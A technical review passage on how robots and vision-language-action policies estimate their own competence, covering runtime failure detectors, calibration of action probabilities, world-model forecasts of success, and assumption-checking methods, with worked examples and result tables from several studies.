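The sensitive threshold with both scores averaged 78% balanced accuracy across the tasks, compared with 69% for the score that Xu and colleagues favour and 68% for STAC. But it interrupted about one successful run in three, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues chose the window and the type of threshold that worked best across these same tasks, so the results on a new task may be worse.

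Conformal prediction can limit false alarms if new successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. FIPER's strict and constant thresholds have this guarantee, but the sensitive one does not. None of them can guarantee catching a minimum share of failures, because that would require data from failed runs.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, raising an alarm when either of two signals is high. If each signal alone causes false alarms in 5% of successful runs, this rule causes them in up to 10%, whereas requiring both signals would keep the rate at 5% or below. But it can also catch failures that only one of the signals reveals.

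One of their signals is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's internal features and those for its training data. The other is the mismatch between successive plans, computed from a single plan each time. They divide it by how far the hand is moving, because an error of a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. Then they smooth it:

new score = 0.9 · old score + 0.1 · latest mismatch

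A single large mismatch therefore raises the score by only a tenth of the mismatch's size, but one that persists for ten planning steps moves the score about 65% of the way to the full value.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are right and the share of failures the monitor catches across all thresholds. It ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5, which has four times as many parameters. A monitor that guessed at random would score the share of runs that fail, so the two ranges are comparable only if the models failed about equally often.

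The combination sometimes did worse than one of its parts. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the mismatch alone scored 0.99 and the feature distance 0.62, while the two together scored 0.74. But the combination was more reliable across tasks, and a developer using a single signal would have to know in advance which one to trust. Combining them added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step of 77 or 136 milliseconds. STAC and the other methods in the comparison could not run in real time on these models.

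### Learning from past failures

The monitors described so far learn from successful runs or training data. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small classifier on both successful and failed runs, using a vision-language-action model's hidden states, the internal numbers from its last layer. The idea came from a plot of these states for ten simulated tasks, where states from failing runs fell into the same region across different tasks. In one run, the states moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

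The classifier needs only a label for each whole run, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. One version turns the hidden state eₜ at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up:

score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training raises this score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. Another version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. Each version adds less than a millisecond per step.

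The tests covered three simulated models, one of them on two sets of tasks. In each set, the researchers kept some tasks out of the classifier's training. The table gives average AUCs for separating failed runs from successful ones.

| Signal | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the chosen actions | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Variance among ten sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 |
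| Mismatch between successive single plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Distance to hidden states of past successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE classifier, adding up scores | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE classifier with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The averages are not strictly comparable because some signals are unavailable for some models. For example, only two models give action probabilities. For those two, the adding classifier had an average AUC of 0.77 on new tasks, so its advantage over action probabilities does not come from averaging over different models.

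Failure data helped most when the classifier learned general patterns from it. In one set of tasks, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance to past successes and failures fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones, while that of the adding classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.85. With another model, however, STAC had the highest AUC on new tasks.

These results required many failures. The experiments on a real arm used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in all. Collecting failures this way does little harm when a robot arm misses a cup, but it would be unacceptable for a car that might hit pedestrians. Monitors that learn only from successes avoid this problem and don't depend on which failures someone happened to record, but they are prone to false alarms when the policy successfully handles something new.

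Studies disagree about how early the classifier warns. *SAFE* reports high accuracy early in a run, potentially before the failure happens. But its AUCs use the highest score in the entire run, so a warning at the very end counts as much as an early one. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that SAFE could not detect a failure until it occurred. ActProbe's method uses only the actions that the policy sends to the robot, so it works without access to the model's internals. It measures the mismatch between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. Its AUC for early detection on new tasks was 9.0% higher than SAFE's.

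### Are the action probabilities calibrated?

A monitor's score can rank runs by risk, but it isn't a competence estimate if it doesn't give a chance of success, as a score of 12 doesn't. Some vision-language-action models produce probabilities. OpenVLA, for example, splits each movement into seven parts, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. For each part, it assigns a probability to every option in a list and chooses one. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and tested whether the average matched the success rate of the whole task.

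The probabilities a policy assigns to its movements are not guaranteed to match its chance of success, because training fits them to the next movement. In simulations with four models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA did not show this pattern clearly. Zollo and Zemel suggest this may be because these two models encode movements in a more complex way, which could weaken the link between the probabilities and success.

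Calibration also changed during a task. For OpenVLA, it improved sharply until about halfway, when confidence tended to differ most between successful and failed runs. After that, it levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle cannot complete its task, but the policy may still give a high probability to its next movement. The halfway point is hard to use in practice, because the researchers calculated it from the length of the finished run.

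In one illustration of a possible use, a robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. The rule was to stop the robot when its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage and its gripper was near an object. This would have stopped one run before the robot touched the bottle and knocked it over, but it would also have stopped another run that went on to succeed.

Zollo and Zemel improved the confidence estimates by averaging them over 20 versions of each instruction, written by a language model. For example, "pick up the coffee cup" became "grab the mug". The robot still followed the original wording. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA.

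In *SAFE*, OpenVLA's action probabilities were also poor at telling failures from successes. Several ways of combining them had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 on new tasks. This doesn't contradict the calibration results, because *SAFE* used harder tasks and combined the probabilities differently. But it suggests that an operator should not rely on action probabilities alone.

### When the policy is consistently wrong

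A robot trained on demonstrations that nearly always show a person putting the red cup on the shelf may pick up the red cup even when someone asks for the blue one. The scene is familiar, the action probabilities are high and each new plan agrees with the last, so signals based on novelty or disagreement may not change. All these signals compare the policy with its own earlier outputs or with its training data, and neither comparison shows whether the robot is doing what the person wanted. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that ignores an instruction or confidently stops.

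Agia and colleagues ran simulated tests in which most failures were of this consistent kind, and STAC caught only 44% of the failures. They therefore combined it with a vision-language model in a monitor called Sentinel. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel caught 93% of the failures, while the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

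The video matters because, when the same model received only a single image in the box-closing task, it raised an alarm in every run. Even with video, it caught only 77% of that task's erratic failures, which are harder to see. The researchers also tested Sentinel on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Mean warning time |
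|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among sampled plans | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (STAC and video) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten out of ten is encouraging, but with so few runs the true detection rate could be much lower.

Signals from inside the policy can catch some consistent failures too. In VLA-FAIL, feature distance tended to work better than plan mismatch when a robot endlessly repeated the same attempt or made default movements that did not suit the situation. In the *SAFE* tests, two models failed to grasp an object but went on to the placing movement as if they were holding it. The classifier raised an alarm even though it had not been trained on these tasks. A classifier can do this only if the hidden states differ between a full and an empty gripper and it has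 learned from similar failures.

A vision-language model can detect failures without being given examples of them, but it responds slowly. GPT-4o, which Agia and colleagues used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average. That is fast enough when a robot has stalled in front of a chair, but too slow when it is about to put a glass down beyond the edge of a table.

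## Forecasting success by simulating the task

An alarm during the run comes too late for an operator who has to decide whether to send the robot at all. A simulation in a world model can give an estimate beforehand:

1. The simulation starts from the present state, such as the car's position, its speed and the weather.
2. The policy chooses an action.
3. The world model draws the next state at random from those that could follow.
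4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the task ends or the time runs out.
5. The software repeats the whole run N times and counts the runs that meet the standard.

competence estimate = (number of runs that meet the standard) / N

If 20 of 25 simulated drives arrive without anyone taking the wheel, the estimated chance of success is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 61 to 91%. With 800 of 1,000 drives, the interval narrows to 77 to 82%. These intervals cover only the chance variation between simulated runs. If the world model assumes a dry road and the real road is wet, more runs narrow the interval but don't correct the resulting error.

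### Why expected reward is not enough

An agent that plans with a Markov decision process already computes a kind of forecast: the expected sum of its rewards, V. In their work on Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), Israelsen, Ahmed and their co-authors explain why V is not a competence estimate. FaMSeC has five factors: alignment with the user's intent, validity of the models and data, quality of the solver (the algorithm that computes the policy), expected outcomes, and past experience. The outcome factor, called *outcome assessment*, measures whether the results the agent can expect are good enough for the evaluator.

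V is an average, so it doesn't show how much results vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short route takes the doughnut truck four steps and the gang catches it at the end 20% of the time. The truck loses 100 points per step and 1,000 for being caught, and gains 1,000 for arriving. It therefore scores 600 on a successful run and −1,400 on a failed one, an average of 200. A longer route of eight steps, which the gang never visits, also scores 200. Without discounting, the two routes have the same expected reward, even though the truck risks capture only on the short one.

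The units of V are also arbitrary. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the truck would make the same decisions and be just as likely to arrive, but V would be ten times as large. A dispatcher who sees a V of 200 therefore can't tell whether the truck will deliver the doughnuts.

Israelsen and colleagues instead compare the simulated outcomes with a standard that the evaluator sets. They call this comparison a *meta-utility*, because it judges the results of a policy that the agent chose by a different measure. The evaluator can change the standard without changing the policy. One candidate was cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks, in which losses count for more than equal gains. However, its curves are hard to determine for individual users, so the researchers chose a simpler ratio from the analysis of investments. If z is the total reward of a run and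 z* is the lowest acceptable total, then

U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

The outcome assessment ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. With z* = 0, the truck has to arrive uncaught in no more than ten steps. On the short route, U is 0.8 × 600 = 480 and L is 0.2 × 1,400 = 280, so the outcome assessment is about 0.26. On the long route it is 1. The measure therefore distinguishes two routes that have the same V.

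Israelsen and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of the optimal policy on each of three road maps. The outcome assessment was −1 on a map where the truck could not escape the gang, still negative on one with few routes to the destination, and positive on one with several escape routes.

The outcome assessment is not a probability, though. In one of the researchers' examples, a run is equally likely to end 25 points above the standard or 5 points below it. The outcome assessment is about 0.67, although half of the runs fail. If only success or failure matters, the evaluator can replace U with the probability p of meeting the standard and L with the probability of missing it. The result is then 2p − 1. For the short route, this is 0.6, which corresponds to an 80% chance of success.

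Total reward also mixes speed with safety. The truck loses points for every step, so the optimal policy takes risks to arrive sooner, and the total doesn't show how well the truck avoids the gang. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses *generalized outcome assessment*, which replaces total reward with results that are meaningful to the operator.

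### Forecasts for a small aircraft

Conlon and colleagues simulated a small uncrewed aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible. For each outcome, such as the number of targets visited, they rank the possible results from worst to best and give them whole numbers z. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable result z*, and then

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), for all z ≥ z*

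L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), for all z < z*

The score is again (U − L)/(U + L). The extra 1 makes a result exactly at the standard count as a success. Suppose the simulated flights visit 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 targets with probabilities of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 10%, and the operator wants at least three. Then U = 0.7, L = 0.6 and the score is about 0.08, although 60% of the flights succeed.

The researchers ran 25 simulated flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

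| Outcome | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

Flights in wind take about as long on average to reach the first target as flights in calm air, but their times vary twice as much, which matters to an operator with a deadline. The software translates each score into words for the operator. If a flight must finish with at least 40% of the battery left, the software reports "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" confidence in wind.

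The labels "very good" and "very bad" may mislead operators, because they are supposed to indicate high certainty of success or failure. If the battery levels were normally distributed with the means and spreads in the table, the scores would be about 0.59 and −0.59, which fall in the ranges for these labels. But the chances of meeting the standard would be only about 70% and 29%, so about three in ten flights rated "very good" would miss it.

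The study shows that the scores respond sensibly to wind, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because Conlon and colleagues did not compare them with separate flights. A learned world model helped the aircraft choose its actions, but the 25 flights took place in the same simulator that represented the real world. The simulations also took 46.7 seconds on a laptop, almost as long as the mission. That delay is acceptable before take-off but awkward in the air, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait for a new forecast.

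### Learning the world model from data

Engineers can write a simulator for an aircraft whose physics they know well. For other systems, a neural network can learn to predict the result of each action. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), produced under a DARPA contract, tests how accurately such a network can forecast success.

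Their world model is a *recurrent variational autoencoder*. During training, an encoder compresses information about each step into a few random numbers, and a decoder learns to predict the next state from them. For forecasting, the researchers discard the encoder and give the decoder fresh random numbers, so the same starting point can lead to many different runs. "Recurrent" means that the network keeps a memory of earlier steps. If s is a state and a an action, the probability of a whole run is

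p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, a₀, …, a_T₋₁) = Π p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

The starting state s₀ is the only real observation, and the model generates everything after it. An error in an early step therefore affects all later ones. If a model overestimates a car's speed by 0.1 metres per second, the predicted position is 6 metres off after a minute.

The model learned from runs with random actions, so it does not depend on any one task or policy and can be reused. But a skilled policy may reach states that random actions rarely produce, and the model has little training data for those states.

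Acharya and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target. They made both tasks less predictable by adding noise to the actions. In another version of Pusher, they varied the arm's strength without giving the model its value. For comparison, they trained a network that predicts a normal distribution for the next state but has no memory, and a recurrent network that predicts a single next state. The table gives Brier scores for 1,000 forecasts on each task.

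| Test | Recurrent autoencoder | Network without memory | Single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole without noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole with noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher without noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher with noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher with hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

The recurrent autoencoder had the best Brier score in every test. On CartPole with noise, both of the other networks scored worse than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. The network with a single prediction can only forecast 0% or 100%, so its Brier score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong, which was nearly half in this test.

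The autoencoder's score of 0.175 on the same task is harder to judge without the success rate. If the pole stayed up in 80% of runs, always forecasting 80% would score slightly better, at 0.16. On Pusher, a calibration curve shows that the autoencoder's predicted probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies, while those of the network without memory were mostly near 0 or 100%.

One set of simulated runs can provide estimates for several outcomes. For one starting position of the Pusher, 100 runs gave an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would go faster than 0.8 metres per second. An operator can therefore choose a new standard without training a new model.

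### When the world model is wrong

An inaccurate world model can produce confident but wrong forecasts. Suppose a car's world model learned from drives with good brakes and predicts that the car will stop in 28 to 32 metres. The brakes have since worn, and the car now needs 36 to 40 metres. If an obstacle is 34 metres ahead, all 1,000 simulated runs end safely. The Wilson interval for the chance of success is 99.6 to 100%, but the real car will hit the obstacle every time.

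Israelsen and Ahmed write that they studied outcome assessment assuming that the model described the task perfectly. Acharya and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their autoencoder covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so its forecasts do not reflect how wrong the model itself may be.

In a follow-up, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, trained an ensemble of these autoencoders. They separate the two kinds of uncertainty with entropy H:

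epistemic uncertainty = H(average forecast) − average H(forecast of each model)

For example, if one model forecasts a 100% chance of success and another forecasts 0%, the average forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit is epistemic uncertainty. If both models forecast 50%, the whole bit is aleatoric. The researchers applied the same calculation to the predicted states of the Pusher, which had 30 seconds to get the ball to the target.

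| Condition | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.129 bits | 0.376 bits | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 bits | 0.508 bits | 75.2% |
| Starting states outside the training range | 0.153 bits | 0.690 bits | 84.3% |

The ensemble was most uncertain about the unfamiliar starting states, yet it gave them a higher chance of success than the noisy runs. An operator who saw only the last column would prefer the unfamiliar task, even though its forecast has the least support in the data. The 84.3% forecast might still be right, but the results were preliminary and the researchers did not compare them with actual success rates. Until someone makes that comparison, an operator needs to see the epistemic uncertainty next to the forecast.

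Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, point out that a model trained on too little data may mistake its own errors for noise in the world. Their remedy has two stages. They first train an ensemble of recurrent networks to predict whole runs. Then they subtract the prediction of a randomly chosen network from what really happened, and train an autoencoder to generate this difference, called the residual:

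forecast = prediction of one network + generated residual

They tested the method on a noisy Pusher and on a simulated aircraft carrying an unknown weight. For each task, they trained one set of models on plenty of data and another on less (a tenth as much for the Pusher). The table gives Brier scores for 250 starting conditions per task. The "full autoencoder" is the 2022 design.

| Task and training data | Residual autoencoder | Full autoencoder | Network without memory |
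|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, plenty | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, little | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Aircraft, plenty | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Aircraft, little | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method was clearly the best of the three, but with little data its forecasts for the aircraft were hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The full autoencoder did worse than that constant forecast in every row, although the same design had scored 0.119 on a noisy Pusher in 2022. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 task had a time limit and different starting conditions. Still, a good score on one version of a task evidently does not guarantee a good score on another.

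An ensemble doesn't solve the problem of the worn brakes either. Its networks would all have learned from drives with good brakes, so they would probably agree, and the epistemic uncertainty would be low.

### Simulating what the cameras see

The models described so far predict a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. A vision-language-action policy needs camera images, so its world model has to generate video. The policy chooses a movement based on a generated image, and the world model generates the next images. At the end, a person or a vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes such simulations as a way to check policies before they control a real robot.

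Most studies measure how well predicted success rates correlate with actual ones. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but it tested only one policy, at different stages of training, on one lifting task, and it used a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026), a broader test, compared predicted and real success rates for 18 robot policies and found a correlation of 0.88. The real rates were also uncertain, because they came from 20 runs per policy. For example, ten successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 70%.

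A high correlation between predicted and actual success rates is enough to choose the best of several policies, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough. If three policies succeed in 10, 30 and 50% of runs and the world model predicts 50, 70 and 90%, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is 40 percentage points too high. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model for evaluating policies has to reproduce their success rates, ranking and risks, not just generate realistic-looking video.

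Several studies have found that forecasts from video are too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies did better in both of the world models tested than on the real robot, at tasks such as putting a banana in a box, though the comparison used only five real runs per policy and task. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its forecasts tended to be too low for actions like those in the training data and too high for unfamiliar ones. The overestimates are dangerous because unfamiliar actions are where the robot is most likely to need help.

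*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause. When a gripper missed an object, earlier world models often generated a video in which the grasp worked. The line that best fitted their forecasts was

predicted success rate = 0.919 × actual success rate + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would thus get a forecast of about 9%, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would get about 91%. DreamTrue's own world model, which was trained further to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its forecasts were 0.4 points too high on average. The test covered four policies on three two-armed tasks at two levels of difficulty, and the actual outcomes came from a conventional simulator.

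The DreamTrue test fed recorded actions into the world model. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), three policies were instead run on 17 tasks, choosing each action based on the images the model had just generated. This is closer to a real forecast but harder, because one wrong image can lead the policy to take an action it would not have taken in reality.

These results are a policy's success rates over many runs of a task. A competence estimate for tonight's drive has to start from tonight's conditions, and an average error of 7 points across tasks does not show how large the error would be for one starting point.

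### Updating the forecast during the run

To keep its forecast up to date, a robot could simulate the task again at every step, but this would take too much computing time. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose a method that repeats the simulation only after a surprise. They call it event-triggered generalized outcome assessment, or ET-GOA:

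1. Before the run, the robot simulates the task, reports its competence estimate and stores the predicted probabilities for every step.
2. At each step, it compares what it observes with the stored prediction for that step.
3. If the observation is surprising enough, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state.
4. It reports the new estimate and replaces the stored predictions.

The measure of surprise is the *surprise index*, the total probability of everything less likely than what the robot observed:

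SI(e) = Σ p(e′), for all e′ with p(e′) < p(e)

For example, suppose the world model predicts a probability of 0.60 that the robot will see no obstacles, 0.30 that it will see one, 0.08 that it will see two and 0.02 that it will see three. If the robot sees two, only seeing three would have been less likely, so the index is 0.02. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues use, so the robot reassesses. If it sees one, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and the robot carries on.

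A low index does not prove that the prediction was wrong. Even if the world model were perfect, with these probabilities the robot would see two or three obstacles and reassess in 10% of cases. These false alarms use computing time but do no other harm. The index also responds when conditions are better than expected, so a robot that expected several obstacles and sees none can raise its estimate.

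Conlon and colleagues tested ET-GOA on a simulated robot that had to deliver supplies to one of three places. Craters could disable the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot chose the destination with the highest estimate and reassessed when the number of craters or dust zones in view was surprising. The researchers ran 100 attempts with this method, 100 with a destination chosen at random, and 100 with a single assessment at the start.

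When the obstacles stayed where the robot expected them, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, and reassessment brought no further benefit. When the researchers moved the obstacles at step 10 without updating the robot's map, ET-GOA delivered significantly more often than either alternative. In another test, they added obstacles at step 10 and removed them at step 30, or the other way round. The robot's estimates fell when obstacles were added and rose when they were removed.

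These conditions were favourable because the world model was an exact copy of the environment except for the obstacles the robot had not yet seen. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, added tests on a real wheeled robot. They measured how well the world model matched reality using the lowest surprise index among the robot's position coordinates. The table gives averages over 20 runs per condition.

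| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the world model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground that it did not include | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The measure fell when it should have, though less sharply on the real robot. Checking for surprise took about 0.003 seconds, while a reassessment with ten simulated runs took about 46 seconds. A higher threshold led to more reassessments, which made the estimates more accurate but took more computing time.

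However, "accurate" here means close to the estimates the robot would have produced by simulating the task at every step with the same world model. The researchers did not compare ET-GOA's estimates with how often the robot reached its goal. If the world model were wrong, both sets of estimates could agree perfectly and still be wrong.

A surprise shows that the prediction was wrong somewhere, but a new simulation helps only if the robot also corrects its world model. In a demonstration, the real robot could do this because it could identify the obstacle in its path, a cardboard box, from a printed tag. It reported "very bad" confidence, then "very good" confidence after a researcher steered it around the box, and it reached the goal. A car with worn brakes might also notice that it was slowing down less than predicted. But if its world model still assumed good brakes, the new simulation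 would start from the right position and speed but repeat the same mistake. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could fill such gaps, for example when the robot's sensors can't distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size.

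## Checking that the design assumptions still hold

The forecast for the car with worn brakes fails because the world model predicts braking as if the brakes were good. The designers could write down the assumption that the car slows at the expected rate and have the car check it on every drive. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method called *assumption-alignment tracking*.

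### From assumptions to a prediction

Their example is a simulated robot that has to reach its charger in a maze within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. One program turns the camera image into a map, a second plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes a camera with little noise, a blue robot, a red charger and nothing else in those colours. The planning program assumes that only the robot moves, and the driving program assumes that the wheels go straight at the expected speed.

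For each assumption, the designers write a *checker*, a small program that uses sensor data to test whether the assumption holds at each step. The noise checker, for example, measures how much the map of obstacles has changed over the last few images. Other checkers test the programs' output, for example by measuring whether the robot is getting closer to the charger. The only assumption the researchers left unchecked was that the camera is where it should be, which was too difficult to test.

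*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) extends the method and tests it on more robots. It also uses *progress checkers*, which measure how the task is going, for example by the robot's average speed. These can reveal problems caused by the failure of an assumption that nobody listed.

A single reading can be wrong, so the method smooths the readings v of each assumption checker into a feature f:

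fₜ = 0.3 fₜ₋₁ + 0.7 vₜ

If 1 stands for a violation and 0 for none, an isolated violation raises the feature to 0.7, and it falls to 0.21 and 0.06 over the next two steps. Three violations in a row raise it to 0.97.

The planning program can already calculate how long the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds. The method multiplies this planned time by a factor η, which it learns from past runs:

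predicted total time = time so far + η · planned remaining time

The robot has stored the features of each moment in its past runs, along with the η that would have given the right answer. It looks up the stored moments with the most similar features (15 in the first study) and gives closer matches more weight. Suppose the robot has been moving for 60 seconds, the plan needs another 80, and the limit is 220. Three similar moments have an η of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They predict total times of 140, 180 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the competence estimate is their combined weight, 0.8 or 80%.

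Because η comes from experience, the robot can learn that some violations hardly matter. A plain list of alarms would treat them all alike.

### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger task, on a simpler maze made of squares, and on the real Sawyer arm with its nine blocks.

| | Charger task | Maze of squares | Block arranging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and drift | The robot's beliefs about walls, goal, rewards and movements | Camera colour, exposure and brightness |
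| Standard | Arrive in time | Arrive in time with few collisions | Finish within 300 seconds |
| Past runs | 82 in two mazes | 1,650 with at most one wrong belief | 30 |
| Test runs | 82 in two other mazes | 1,500 with two wrong beliefs | 30 |

In the charger task, runs with more violations per unit of time took longer, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.89 in each of the four mazes. In all three studies, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the permitted time. With an overhead camera, the assumption checkers gave useful predictions much earlier, while the progress checkers needed time to collect evidence. In the maze of squares, the robot could sense only the neighbouring squares, so it had to move around before it could discover that its beliefs were wrong.

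This method is the success model to which Cao and colleagues later added a checking model. Their scores for it were much worse on the real arm than in the charger task. Each time step counts as one case in these scores (5,612 in the arm test), but steps from the same run are similar, so the scores rest on far fewer independent cases.

### Missed assumptions and harmless violations

The most informative tests changed conditions partway through a run, though each was done only once. When camera noise began 60 seconds into the charger task, the estimate based on assumption checkers fell at once, but the estimate based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well.

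In another run, the researchers damaged the robot's steering so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the competence estimate stayed high for a long time. The past runs contained only milder drift, which the robot had often coped with. Correctly identifying the broken assumption was therefore not enough to predict the result.

For the first minute of the arm's run, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The assumption checkers still predicted success, because the checker for the assumption that nothing else moves did not work as intended and no past run had included such interference. The progress checkers showed after 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was making no progress. In the maze of squares, the researchers had written no assumption checker for hitting walls. The robot began to hit a wall often after step 29, but the estimate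 based on assumption checkers did not respond until step 36.

A violation can also be harmless. During one run of the arm, a slight change in the light set off the checkers for brightness and the state of the table. Other checkers still found all nine blocks, similar cases had occurred in past runs, and the estimate stayed high. The arm finished in just under a minute.

Learning which violations matter requires runs in which things go wrong, and these can damage a robot. Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023), in *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, therefore trained detectors on normal runs alone. The best detectors separated normal from abnormal conditions with an AUC of 0.968 in the charger task and 0.932 on the arm, but the researchers reported only the best settings they tried. Like other novelty detectors, they do not predict whether the robot will fail. Even in normal,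 successful runs, the checker that tested whether the robot was getting closer to the charger reported violations, because the robot's path was not always ideal.

A checker's main advantage over most learned estimates is that it identifies something a person can fix. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024), a simulated robot arranging blocks lists the violated assumptions and recalculates its chance of success as if one of them held. In one run, the robot estimated its chance of success at about 5%, or 75% if it could grip the blocks as they lay. A few steps later this assumption held, and the estimate rose to about 75%. But the model learned only which readings tend to accompany success, so changing one reading while keeping the others fixed does not prove what caused the problem. The study also had only 66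 runs, 19 of them used for testing.

The checkers also take a lot of work to write. The programs that control the robot in the charger task have about 1,100 lines of code, while those that assess it have more than 2,700. Some of this code may be unnecessary, since the sensor checkers alone were nearly as good as the full set at separating successes from failures early in a run, probably because one fault tends to set off several checkers. A designer would still need test runs to find out which checkers to keep.

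Israelsen and colleagues doubt that the approach can work for complex systems. They argue that such a system may rest on too many assumptions to list, and that checking them could take more computing than the task itself. They add that a violated assumption does not always lead to failure, since the doughnut truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down.

Designers can at least record what they are unable to check. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) generate a written description of a robot that marks such gaps as "unknown". For their simulated robot, a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as ordered. Whether they still hold the object is unknown, because the robot has no sensor for it. Given the description, a language-model agent took 50 minutes to write a working program for putting a drink can on a sofa, while without it the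 agent had no successful grasp after 110 minutes. The comparison used one run of each kind and tested whether the description helps an agent write a program, not whether it helps predict success.

### Assessing the decision process instead

Israelsen and colleagues' own framework, FaMSeC, uses factors that assess whole parts of the decision process, rather than checking assumptions one by one. The table shows the four factors other than outcome assessment.

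| Factor | What it assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Solver quality | Whether the plan is close to the best available | Computed for the doughnut truck |
| Model quality | Whether the model's predictions match what happens | Partly computed, through the surprise index |
| Alignment with intent | Whether the task description matches what the user wants | Proposal |
| Past experience | What earlier runs and other robots' runs add | Proposal |

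In 2022, Israelsen and Ahmed wrote that they had studied only outcome assessment and solver quality .

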